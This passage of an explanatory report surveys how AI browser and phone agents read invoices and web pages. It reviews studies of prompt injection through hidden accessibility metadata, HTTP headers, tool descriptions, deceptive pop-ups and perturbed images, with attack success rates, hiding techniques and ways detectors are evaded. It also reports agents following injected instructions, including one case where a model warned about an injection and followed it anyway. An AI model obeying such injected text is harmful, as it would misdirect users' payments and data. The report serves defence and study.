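The model makes half as many errors as the extractor but causes more wrong payments. It would need checks that catch half of its errors to match the extractor. If the company switched off the extractor's checks, the extractor's rate of undetected errors would rise to 4 per cent, more than twice the model's.

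The formula counts all errors equally, so a one-cent error weighs as much as a payment of 1.25 euros instead of 1,250. It also ignores false alarms. A check that rejects every invoice catches 100 per cent of errors but is useless. If the extractor's checks also rejected 3 per cent of the 9,600 correct readings, staff would have to clear 288 false alarms along with the 300 real errors.

### Extractor errors that raise an alarm

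An extractor returns named fields, so ordinary code can test them. If the supplier removes the invoice table from the portal, the extractor may raise an exception. If the "Total" row gets a new name, the extractor may return an empty field, and a rule that requires a total will reject the invoice. If the columns move and the extractor reads the due date instead of the amount, a type check will reject "14 May".

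Checks that compare fields can catch more errors. Invoice 2041 has a net amount of 1,050.42 euros and tax of 199.58, which add up to 1,250.00. If the extractor returned the net amount as the total, the net amount and tax would not add up to that total, and the harness could stop the payment.

A developer has to write these checks and decide what happens when one fails. Some programs fill in a default when a value is missing, as Khatchadourian's did when it couldn't find a valid decision in a model's reply. If an invoice program fills in last month's amount when the total is missing, it hides an error that would have been obvious.

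### Extractor errors that pass every check

A rule can require only what the developer thought to expect, such as an invoice total. TinyFish's *What Browser Agents See Before They Think*, a vendor's newsletter, lists charts, custom editors and games as content that may have no entries in the accessibility tree. If a supplier's portal draws the whole invoice on a canvas, the missing total will probably trigger an alarm. But if the portal draws only an "Invoice withdrawn" notice on the canvas and shows the rest as ordinary text, the extractor will return every required field and the agent may pay the invoice.

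A filter that removes the notice because users can't click on it has the same effect.

The tree can also include elements that the user can't see. *Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that test the touchscreens in Volvo's vehicles, notes that Android's version of the tree may include elements that are off the screen or behind something else. Suppose the portal displays a dialog saying that the invoice has changed and the user must reload the page. The old total and the Pay button behind the dialog are still in the tree, and both look normal to a program.

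An element's recorded state may also be wrong. Khoee and colleagues describe a media control whose playing state differs between the tree and the screenshot. A web page can open a menu without updating the attribute that marks it as open, so an agent that relies on the tree can't tell whether its click worked. An outdated capture is just as hard to detect, because an old total still has the right format.

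Wider use of accessibility labels doesn't necessarily help. According to TinyFish, 2026 data from the accessibility organisation WebAIM showed that use of ARIA had risen 27 per cent in a year, and that pages with ARIA had more errors on average than pages without it. ARIA may not cause the errors, since complicated pages may need more of it, but an extractor can't assume that a page is correct because it has labels.

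### A number in the wrong format

Suppose the extractor's number parser, under American settings, stops at the comma and reads "1.250,00" as 1.25 every time. The result is a positive number, so it passes a type check and a basic range check.

The sum check catches the error on invoice 2041, though partly by luck. The tax, "199,58", has no thousands point, so the parser returns 199, and the three figures, 1.05, 199 and 1.25, don't add up. On a larger invoice with a net amount of 10.000,00 euros, tax of 1.900,00 and a total of 11.900,00, the parser returns 10, 1.9 and 11.9. These add up, so the check passes although every amount is a thousand times too small.

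Testing may not reveal the bug either. The parser correctly reads "850,00" as 850, so a developer who tried it only on small, round amounts would find nothing wrong.

One faulty rule affects every invoice in the same format, which makes this kind of error damaging but also fairly easy to find. If the bug affects 30 per cent of the company's invoices, a random sample of ten has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one affected invoice. If a model misreads 2 per cent of invoices at random, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of ten is only 18 per cent.

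Finding one error also helps the company find others caused by the same rule. After correcting the rule, the company can run the old and new versions on every stored capture. It may have paid the wrong amount wherever the outputs differ. If it has deleted the captures, it can only search its records for suspiciously small payments.

Models can also make systematic errors, such as repeatedly misreading a particular typeface. A company could look for these errors by running a newer model on all its stored screenshots and comparing the results. Where the results differ, either model could be wrong, so someone would have to check the invoice.

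### Labels that contradict the page

An extractor can copy a label perfectly and still mislead the agent if the label is wrong. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test in which Merj, a web consultancy, gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked an agent to save a document. The agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs.

The 25 errors in a row are unlikely to be chance. An agent that made this mistake 80 per cent of the time would have had a probability of less than 0.4 per cent of making it 25 times in a row. Merj built the page to mislead, so the test doesn't measure how often real websites have labels this bad. Zecchini warns that the findings apply to particular versions of the agents, and that a scenario that failed in December may pass today.

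A check on the format of the agent's requests would not have caught the mistake, since clicking Cancel is a valid action. A program would have had to check whether the document was saved to detect it. Merj's monitoring system does this by recording what the agent did, whether the intended change occurred, and where the sequence failed. The consultancy therefore has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can apply the same check, however the agent reads the page.

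Without such a check, the website's owner is unlikely to notice. A person who can't use a button may complain to the supplier, but an agent typically gives up or tries again without reporting the cause. According to Zecchini, an agent that retries a form eleven times may look like one unusually persistent customer in the site's statistics. The labels in this test were deliberately wrong, and an attacker could write similar ones to misdirect an agent.

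### How often models misread simple things

A model that misreads its input raises no exception, because it always returns something, usually in fluent text. Researchers need questions with known answers to count these errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 easy questions. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

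The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants, so the researchers can measure consistency as well as accuracy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4 per cent, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

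Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. A company with an invoice agent is in the same situation, because a successful demonstration on one invoice is little evidence that the agent will read the next hundred correctly, including those with a slightly different layout.

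Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A company therefore can't count on more thinking time to fix misread totals.

These scores are not error rates for invoices. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrongly in four tries, so the test concentrates on known weak points. The questions also come without tools or a surrounding task.

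*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning about scenes, classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. It attributed 53 per cent to visual perception, 41 per cent to inferring things the picture implies but does not show directly, and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. The most common single causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21 per cent) and misidentifying an object, a person or a role (20 per cent). On an invoice, the equivalent errors would be overlooking the line through a cancelled total and mistaking the net amount for the amount due. A large share of perception errors is to be expected because every task in the test involves images, but the small share of reasoning errors is notable.

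### Which of an agent's mistakes a check could catch

An agent has more ways to fail than a model answering a single question. The four types of failure that Choi and colleagues distinguish would leave different signs in the invoice task:

| Failure | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The portal rejects the payment, but the agent moves on | The payment status in the portal |
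| Visual state misunderstanding | The agent believes invoice 2041 is open, but the screen shows 2014 | The invoice number in the submitted form |
| Hidden operation blindness | The agent never opens the menu that contains "Request approval" | A missing approval record |
| Grounding error | The click lands just beside the Pay button | The page doesn't change |

The researchers used a language model to label the failures of GPT-5.4-mini on three benchmarks. On OSWorld, the desktop test, 73.1 per cent of labelled cases involved visual state misunderstanding and 27.5 per cent involved a grounding error. On WebForge, a set of browser tasks, 70 per cent involved a grounding error, which the researchers attributed to crowded pages with many small controls. One run can have several labels, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

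The mix of failures affects how many a company can detect. A program that checks whether the page changed after a click will catch many clicks that miss, but few misread figures. When the researchers gave the agent full screenshots from relevant earlier runs, visual misunderstandings on OSWorld fell from 73.1 to 69.6 per cent, while grounding errors rose from 27.5 to 36.1 per cent. Such a shift could change the undetected error rate even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

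The figures may also understate silent errors. The labelling model assigned a type only when the evidence was directly visible in the run's record. If an agent misread a total and entered a plausible number without explanation, the record might have contained nothing to label.

### Mistakes hidden inside successful runs

A correct final result can hide errors made along the way. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced GraceBench in *How GUI Agents Fail* to find such errors. They mapped ten Android apps as graphs, with screens as nodes and the actions that lead from one screen to another as links. They then ran 11 models on 169 tasks, with both short and detailed instructions, for 3,718 runs in total. The agents received only screenshots. An automated evaluator used video of each step to place the agent on the map and judge whether it was making progress, stuck, off course or recovering.

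A deviation or a loop occurred in 51.24 per cent of the successful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of all the models but the lowest recovery ability, a score that combines how often and how quickly an agent gets back on course.

Many of these detours may be harmless. An agent that opens invoice 2014, notices the mistake and returns to 2041 has wasted a few seconds. If it presses "Dispute invoice" before returning, the final payment will still be correct but the supplier will have received a complaint. A check on the payment alone would pass both runs.

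The benchmark doesn't isolate reading errors, since an agent can also go off course because of a bad plan. Its results also depend on the maps, because a valid route missing from a map would count as a deviation. The study included no agents that read through an extractor, so it can't show whether such agents take fewer detours.

An older study, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), did test both kinds of agent, on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website with advertisements for subscriptions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ran through Browser Use, a framework that relies mainly on the DOM, while OpenAI's Operator worked from pixels. All of these systems are now several generations old.

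In 40 runs per model on tasks that led to a subscription, the three DOM agents used a strip at the bottom of the page or a link in the header, except in one run, when Gemini entered the address directly. They never clicked the side banners, which were images inside ordinary links and led to the same offer. When the researchers placed a real button over each banner, the agents clicked one of them.

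This suggests that the DOM agents overlooked the banners because of how the page's code described them. Yet Operator also ignored them, in 30 runs, although it could see the images. An agent that doesn't click on something may not have noticed it, or may have seen it and preferred another route. If a side banner on the supplier's portal offered a 2 per cent discount for early payment, either kind of agent might pay the full amount and report success.

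The study had better records for the DOM agents. Browser Use saved each action, the model's stated reason and a recording of the screen. Operator provided no full record of its actions, so a person had to write down what it did. This difference came from the products, since a harness can also save every action of a screenshot agent.

### Do tools fail loudly and models silently?

Tool errors show up while model errors stay hidden only when someone has built checks for the tool and none for the model. An extractor without checks will return a misread value such as 1.25 with no warning, just as a model will.

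Checks can also make a model's errors visible. The harness that Volvo built for its own tests requires the model to name a tool and supply its arguments in a fixed format. The harness confirms that the tool exists and that the arguments fit, and it records an invalid request as a failed step. This catches, for example, a button-press request that lacks coordinates, but not a correctly written request to press the wrong button.

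A company could likewise require its invoice model to return the net amount, the tax and the total as separate fields, then check that the first two add up to the third. In the invented example, if such checks raised the share of errors detected from 10 to 60 per cent, the model's rate of undetected errors would fall to 0.8 per cent, below the extractor's 1 per cent.

Checking that the net amount and tax add up to the total is weaker evidence of a correct reading when a model reads the invoice than when an extractor does. An extractor reads the three cells separately, but a model may calculate the total from the other two figures instead of reading it. The figures will then add up even if the invoice shows a different total. A better test compares the model's figure with something it did not produce, such as the purchase order or a second reading by an extractor.

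To find out which method leaves fewer hidden errors, the company has to test both on its own invoices. Silent errors leave no mark in the log, so people have to read a random sample of invoices, including those that passed every check, and compare the true figures with the agent's. For each method, the results fall into four groups:

| | Checks accept it | Checks reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | Normal payment | False alarm |
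| Wrong reading | Silent error | Detected error |

The sample has to be large. If a sample of 300 accepted readings contains no errors, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of accepted readings are wrong. To distinguish reliably between undetected error rates of 1 and 1.8 per cent, it would need to check a few thousand invoices.

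## Malicious content delivered through structured data

The misleading labels in Merj's test named the wrong button. An attacker who can write a label can also put instructions for the agent in it, and an extractor that works correctly will pass them on word for word.

The snapshots described in *Building Browser Agents* give each element's role, label, description and focus state. The browser works out the role and focus state, but whoever wrote the page supplies the label and description. Suppose an attacker gains access to the supplier's portal and adds a description to the Pay button that tells the agent to use a different bank account. The description doesn't appear on the screen. The extractor is deterministic and accurate, but it has no rule for recognising instructions, so it copies the description into the observation that the model receives.

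The model then receives the attacker's sentence along with the user's request. In guidance for developers whose agents use WebMCP, Google (2026) explains that language models treat instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, and that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. Screenshots can also carry text that people can't see, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) demonstrated on phones in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*.

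### Nine routes into an Android agent

In *Not an A11y* ("A11y" is short for "accessibility"), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested how easily text on a phone can redirect an agent. They placed instructions in nine locations an agent might read during an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's calendar. In eight of them, the instruction was to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer, as a harmless substitute for stealing data. The ninth location was a guide to a particular app that one framework gives to its planner. The instructions there were to take other unauthorised actions, such as passing on sensitive information, and they reached the model without going through the accessibility tree.

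The experiments used Samsung phones, two open models (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B) and two agent frameworks that rely mainly on the accessibility tree. MobileRun ran in four configurations, with or without a separate planning step and with or without screenshots. Mobile-Use ran in one configuration, which included screenshots. Each setting had five trials, for a total of 340 with MobileRun and 80 with Mobile-Use. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's task and revealed the result. The table shows the percentage of trials with successful attacks.

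| Location of the instruction | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80 | 25 | 80 | 0 |
| Overlay in the same app | 75 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Overlay from another app | 50 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Hidden accessibility metadata | 95 | 65 | 80 | 40 |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Calendar event description | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
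| Note | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Notes field of a contact | 85 | 65 | 60 | 0 |
| Planning guide | 100 | 100 | not tested | not tested |

Only the hidden metadata attack uses text that is in the tree but not on the screen. In MobileRun it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with Gemma and 13 of 20 with Qwen, about as often as the text on the web page. Hiding the instruction therefore didn't make the agent much more likely to follow it, but it does help the attacker, because a user watching the phone sees nothing unusual until the agent opens the settings.

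Some failed attacks still changed what the agent did. In Mobile-Use with Qwen, the hidden-metadata attack succeeded in two of five trials, but the agent took at least one unauthorised step in four of them. A single step could be enough to cause harm if the hidden instruction were to press "Pay".

A screenshot might be expected to help, because the model could notice that an instruction in the tree is missing from the screen. The results for MobileRun, averaged over all the routes tested in each configuration, were mixed:

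| Configuration | Attack success, tree only | Attack success, tree and screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, direct | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gemma, with planning step | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, direct | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Qwen, with planning step | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The comparison with screenshots should have helped most against hidden metadata, but it made no difference overall. Across both models and both modes, the attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials without screenshots and 16 of 20 with them. Most of the large drop for Gemma came from notifications and overlays.

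With five trials per setting, one success moves a rate by 20 percentage points, so small differences in these tables mean little. Some gaps are too large to be noise, however. Averaged over the routes, attacks succeeded 82 per cent of the time in MobileRun with Gemma and 15 per cent in Mobile-Use with Qwen, although both agents read the tree. The risk therefore depends heavily on the model and the harness, as well as on the form of the input. The study included no commercial models, and the phones may have kept traces of earlier trials, such as a settings page that was already open.

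### Injections on the live web

Researchers wrote all of those instructions. To find injections already on websites, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, reviewed the matches, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

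In the archive, about eight pages in a million contained a confirmed injection. The true rate is probably higher, because the search could miss injections that were disguised, written in other languages, or shown only to AI agents. The archive also has few pages that require a login, such as those on a supplier's portal.

Site operators had placed 78 per cent of the injections on their own pages, and many of the injections were not attacks on users. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt or degrade an AI system's output, often by making it produce nonsense. A further aim, in 4,093 cases, was to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, while 3,096 injections were meant to expose automated visitors and only 13 to extract secrets. An injection could belong to several groups. Text intended for a data-collecting crawler could still disrupt an invoice agent.

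More than 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to people. Of these, 10,779 were in parts of the response that a browser never displays, including 7,887 in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. The others were in code comments, page metadata and data meant for search engines. The extractor affects which of these the model receives. An accessibility tree contains neither headers nor comments, raw HTML includes the comments, and a harness that passes on the whole response includes both.

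The remaining 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers revisited those pages in January 2026, 1,583 injections had gone and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the 2,939 still there, 2,703 were hidden by the way the page was displayed. The researchers identified the techniques with tests in code:

| Hiding technique | Injections | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Text colour close to the background | 2,397 | Contrast ratio below 4.5 |
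| Another element on top | 1,860 | Ask the browser which element is in front at that point |
| Position outside the visible window | 1,802 | Compare the element's position with the window |
| Tiny text | 1,358 | Font size of 1 pixel or less |
| Tiny element | 851 | Width or height of 1 pixel or less |
| Display switched off | 281 | Read the display and visibility settings |
| Clipping | 108 | Read the clipping settings |
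| Placement behind other layers | 29 | Negative stacking order |
| Full transparency | 20 | Opacity of zero |
| Position far off the page | 20 | Large negative offsets |

The counts add up to far more than 2,703 because many injections combined several techniques. Most of these techniques, though not `display: none`, leave the text in the accessibility tree.

Some of the injections counted as "hidden" under these thresholds may have been readable. A contrast ratio of 4.5 is also the usual minimum for ordinary text in W3C's accessibility guidelines, and many people can read text slightly below it. The window test may also flag text that a user would reach by scrolling.

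To test whether models follow such text, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs with plain text, 1.1 per cent with HTML, 1.1 per cent with a structured snapshot of the displayed page and 0.2 per cent with the raw server response. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to markup, which plain text lacks and which gives the model clues that a passage is hidden or is not part of the main content.

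The figures for HTML and raw responses overstate the models' resistance to injection. These inputs were often too long, and the models failed to produce a usable answer in 20 and 26 per cent of runs respectively, so they couldn't follow the injection in those runs. Snapshots caused errors in only 3.5 per cent of runs, so their results are better evidence that structure helps. However, snapshots leave out headers and comments, so the injection may never have reached the model in some runs. In six cases, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

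These rates are far below those in the Android study. One likely reason is that several of that study's instructions were written to look like part of the user's task, such as an extra item on a shopping list, while most injections on the live web are generic. 54 templates account for 95 per cent of them.

### One injection, several inputs

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, directly tested the effect of tailoring. Their benchmark, TRAP, uses copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, and counts an attack as successful if the agent clicks a button or link that leads to the attacker's site. Attacks succeeded in 25 per cent of 3,780 runs across six models, all since superseded. When the researchers changed up to a fifth of the injected text on a calendar task to refer to the user's request, successful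 attacks rose from 7 to 39 in 210 runs. An attacker who knows that agents visit the supplier's portal to pay invoices could tailor the text in the same way.

The main TRAP experiments used only accessibility trees. To check that choice, Korgul and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site with and without screenshots. With the tree alone, 9 of 104 attacks succeeded (8.7 per cent), compared with 11 of 105 (10.5 per cent) when the agent also received a screenshot. The difference is not statistically significant, but the test was too small to show that the two inputs are equally safe. Adding screenshots could plausibly have lowered the attack success rate by about 6 percentage points or raised it by about 10. The agent also completed only about one in ten of its ordinary tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about more capable agents. It did not include an agent that used screenshots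 alone.

The researchers preferred trees because they give deterministic, reproducible observations, work with the widest range of models at lower cost, and guarantee that the injected text appears in the agent's input exactly as written. This last property ensures that every model in an experiment faces the same attack, but it also means that a company's extractor will deliver an attacker's wording intact.

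A second input doesn't necessarily give the agent an independent source, because one change to a page can affect both inputs. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks on web agents and listed the inputs that each one contaminates. Four of them, which use pop-ups, malicious posts, messages or added page elements, reach both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. If an attacker posts a comment on the supplier's invoice page, for example, its text appears in the DOM, the tree and the screenshot. The other two attacks alter images or pixels and also contaminate image captions or the page's HTML.

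Checking both text and screenshots can still help a company detect an attack. The researchers tested 12 detectors, some for text and some for images. The best single text detector caught about 1 per cent of the pop-up attacks, apparently because additional text obscured the instructions, while GPT-4o caught 75 per cent from screenshots. When added page elements contained explicit instructions, the best text detector caught all of them and the best image detector caught 78 per cent. The text detectors caught none of the added elements that lacked explicit instructions, such as a form field that quietly collects personal data.

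Detectors are also easy to weaken by rewording attacks. When the researchers removed explicit instructions from malicious posts but kept their purpose, the detection rate of one of the best text detectors fell from 70 to 36 per cent. Combining all the text detectors catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The combination wrongly flagged about 2.5 per cent of passages in harmless comments and issue reports. At an average of 6.7 passages per page, it would flag about 15 per cent of harmless pages, assuming independent errors.

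### Poisoned tool descriptions

Malicious text can still reach the model through a typed interface, because the model reads both the definition that the site supplies for each WebMCP tool and the data the tool returns. Google warns that a malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description, and that an honest site can return malicious text that someone else wrote. If the supplier's `get_invoice` tool returns a comments field along with the amount, anyone who can comment on the invoice can put instructions there for the agent to read.

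A poisoned tool definition can reach the model even if the model never calls the tool. A site's script can also register or replace tools while the agent is working, so a reviewer needs the list of tool definitions at each step.

Google recommends several controls that ordinary code can enforce. The harness can reject responses above a fixed length, restrict the agent to websites relevant to the task, and ask the user to confirm actions. Google also recommends measures that work only some of the time, such as marking untrusted text with delimiters, scanning it with a classifier, or encoding it in Base64, which replaces it with a string of letters, digits and symbols. The model must decode the string before using the text, and is instructed to treat the result as data. Encoding the text prevents an attacker from faking the closing delimiter, but it increases the number of tokens by about a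 third and still relies on the model to ignore any commands in the text.

In a companion guide for websites, last updated in September 2026, Google (2026) asks developers to label their tools. One label marks output that may contain untrusted content, another marks actions with serious consequences, such as transferring money, and a third marks tools that only read data. These labels can help an agent decide when to be careful if the supplier is honest, but a malicious site can leave out the first two and falsely claim the third. According to the draft minutes in W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), one participant said more generally that a browser can't tell an honest site's hints from a malicious site's.

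The guide also recommends limiting a tool's description to 500 characters and its output to 1,500. Google presents these limits as a way to avoid triggering agents' safeguards. An injection of the average length in TRAP, 787 characters, would still fit in a single tool response.

### What structure offers a defender

Structured input makes an attack easier to investigate. If the harness stored the observation, a reviewer can find the injected text exactly as the model received it and trace it to the element it came from. The company can then search every stored observation for the same wording to find other runs that received it.

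The stored tree matters because the model may not explain its actions. In one TRAP run, GPT-5 clicked the attacker's button without explaining why, and the researchers suggest that the injected text may have caused this omission by asking for brevity. The stored tree would still contain that text, but it wouldn't prove that the text caused the click. In two TRAP runs with the same injection, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the attacker's link in one and dismissed it as a distraction in the other.

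In the W3C discussion, one participant argued that agents should never receive anything different from what people see, because otherwise nobody could diagnose attacks. Another replied that some users already receive different content, such as alternative text describing images for people who can't see them. A complete capture eases the first participant's concern, because a reviewer can compare the tree with the displayed page and list the differences.

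A harness can make the same comparison before the model reads anything, using visibility tests like those in the live-web survey. It could remove text that fails a test or mark it as hidden, but removing all of it would also remove useful labels, such as "Pay invoice 2041". Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest checking the tree against the screenshot, but they haven't tested this defence. The check wouldn't stop visible instructions, which were often as effective as hidden ones in their study.

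A more reliable restriction is to remove free text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets only four kinds of value pass from untrusted content to the model that acts: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can contain an instruction. The design also limits the length of lists, because a long series of numbers could encode text.

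In their shopping agent, one model reads the product reviews but can't act. For each review, it returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The acting model receives the median scores and the number of reviews, but none of their wording. The researchers tested three agents with and without the restriction:

| Agent | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, typed fields | Attack success, free text | Attack success, typed fields |
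|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zero attack success rates follow from the design, so they should also hold for attacks the researchers didn't try. The restriction barely reduced performance where a few numbers or time slots were enough. The bug-fixing agent did much worse because a file name, a line number and a category can't replace a bug report's explanation.

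Jacob and colleagues use a model to fill in the fields, but a deterministic extractor can apply the same restriction. For invoice 2041, it could return the total as a number, the due date as a date and the currency from a fixed list. Names, payment references and comments are harder to restrict. A harness can keep them away from the planning model, for example by replacing untrusted text in the accessibility tree with variables, as in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Google calls Chrome's planning model "inherently vulnerable" because it reads page content. A separate model, isolated from that content, checks its actions.

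Typed fields stop instructions but not false values, and Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their guarantee. If an attacker replaces the supplier's account number on the invoice page, the extractor will return a correctly formatted number and the agent may pay the attacker. To catch this, the harness has to compare the number with one the company obtained elsewhere, such as the one it used for earlier payments.

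## Malicious content delivered through images and rendered text

An agent that works from pixels alone never receives text hidden in a page's code, but anyone who controls part of the visible page can still influence it. On the supplier's portal, an attacker could:

- put readable text in the picture, such as a pop-up that tells the agent to sign in again;
- alter the pixels of an image by amounts that people may not notice but that change the model's choice;
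- change the page after the agent has taken its screenshot, so that a click on the Pay button activates something else.

A defence that stops one of these attacks can be useless against another, and they leave different evidence behind.

### Pop-ups with harmless wording

Earlier tests of visual injection often used pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses pop-ups that look like routine session-expiry notices, checks that the visitor is human, or offers of notifications. Clicking the button downloads a file or opens the attacker's page, but the link's address appears only in the page's HTML, not in the screenshot.

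The experiment used two agents, both running Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One received only screenshots, while the other also received a numbered list of the interactive DOM elements with their roles and labels. Each agent faced 180 pages, one for each combination of ten websites, six pop-ups and three attack aims: making the agent download a file, type into a fake sign-in form or grant a permission. An attack succeeded if the agent took the intended action before a defence intervened.

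The researchers first used fixed pop-ups, then let a language model adapt each one. The model tried up to ten versions of each pop-up, using the defence's feedback on one to improve the next. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded, for four of the defences.

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adapted | With DOM elements, fixed | With DOM elements, adapted |
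|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | not tested | 89.3 | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

Averaged over all the defences, adapted attacks succeeded in 91.87 per cent of runs against the screenshot agent and 91.99 per cent against the agent with DOM elements. This shows that an element list is no reliable protection. The averages don't prove that the two inputs are equally safe, because they cover ten and eleven defences respectively and the agents worked with different window sizes and sign-in layouts.

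The list also lacked the most useful fact, the address the button linked to. Ordinary code can read that address in the HTML and block links to unfamiliar sites. Google similarly recommends restricting agents to relevant websites. The defences in the benchmark did not include a list of permitted sites.

Some of the apparent protection was accidental. In the tests with DOM elements, plain borders around the screenshots pushed most pages below SnapGuard's threshold for image complexity, which triggered an alarm. Adapted pages mostly avoided the alarm. WARD-2B, SnapGuard and DeAction had reduced successful attacks on the same agent to zero against older pop-ups with explicit instructions, so a company that tested only those pop-ups would have badly overestimated its defences.

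A version of WARD-2B retrained on the new pop-ups stopped every fixed attack, but it also raised false alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups, 38.9 per cent of them for the screenshot agent and 76.7 per cent for the other. Suppliers' portals sometimes end a session and ask the user to sign in again, so such a detector would often interrupt legitimate payments.

The attacker didn't need access to any model's internal workings. Pages that had reliably worked against Qwen also worked, unchanged, against two other models. On Gemma 4 12B, the average success rate was 84 per cent with DOM elements and 92 per cent without them. On Muse Glimmer 30B, it was 95 per cent with DOM elements and 84 per cent without them. The study included no large commercial models.

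### Detecting an attack from the screenshot

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) performed better in its developers' tests, which used fixed attacks. The detector needs only the screenshot. It measures how much brightness varies from pixel to pixel, because manipulated pages tended to be unusually smooth. It also runs character recognition on the image twice, once unaltered and once with near-white areas inverted to bring out faint text, then searches the results for phrases such as requests for passwords.

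The researchers used 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images. SnapGuard caught 66 per cent of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 9 per cent of harmless images. GPT-4o, which they asked to judge the same images, caught 55 per cent and raised no false alarms. The averages conceal a sharp difference between readable text and altered pixels:

| Attack | Caught by SnapGuard (%) | Caught by GPT-4o (%) |
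|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | 70 | 84 |
| Malicious posts and comments | 71 | 92 |
| Instructions in ordinary interface elements, browser agents | 82 | 89 |
| Instructions in ordinary interface elements, desktop agents | 81 | 93 |
| Pixel changes across a whole page | 53 | 0 |
| Altered product images, supplied as separate images | 75 | 4 |
| Altered product images, supplied as screenshots | 13 | 0 |

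GPT-4o is an old model, but its pattern of results makes sense because a model can recognise a suspicious instruction by reading it, whereas an altered product photo contains no instruction to read. For the same reason, detectors designed for text did poorly when Du and colleagues gave them text recovered from the screenshots. The best of the five caught 29 per cent of attacks on average, and none caught any of the altered product images supplied separately.

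SnapGuard takes 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o, so an agent could run it at every step. But it raised false alarms on 14 per cent of harmless screenshots. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten harmless screens is 78 per cent.

### Pixel changes that steer a click

Suppose the company asks its agent to order printer paper from an online marketplace where several sellers have suitable offers. One seller has slightly altered the pixels of a product photo. The photo still shows a packet of paper and the page's code is unchanged, but the agent now clicks that seller's offer.

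In Han and colleagues' WebMirage attack, the attacker controls one image while the agent is running but can't change the page's code, the user's request or the agent. The attacker designs the image beforehand, using full access to the agent's code and model. Such access is realistic for open models but not for most commercial ones. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) assume a similar attacker in *MIRAGE: Stealthy Visual Prompt Injection for Vulnerability Detection in Web Agents*, where an advertiser on a trusted website controls a single ad slot.

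Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks, 1,710 on 13 public websites and the rest in a simulated shop. They swapped in the altered images inside their own browser, so the real websites never received them. They also kept only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without the attack, so every success was a changed decision. On average, the browser clicked the attacker's item in 91.9 per cent of cases, compared with 17.4 per cent for the best earlier attack.

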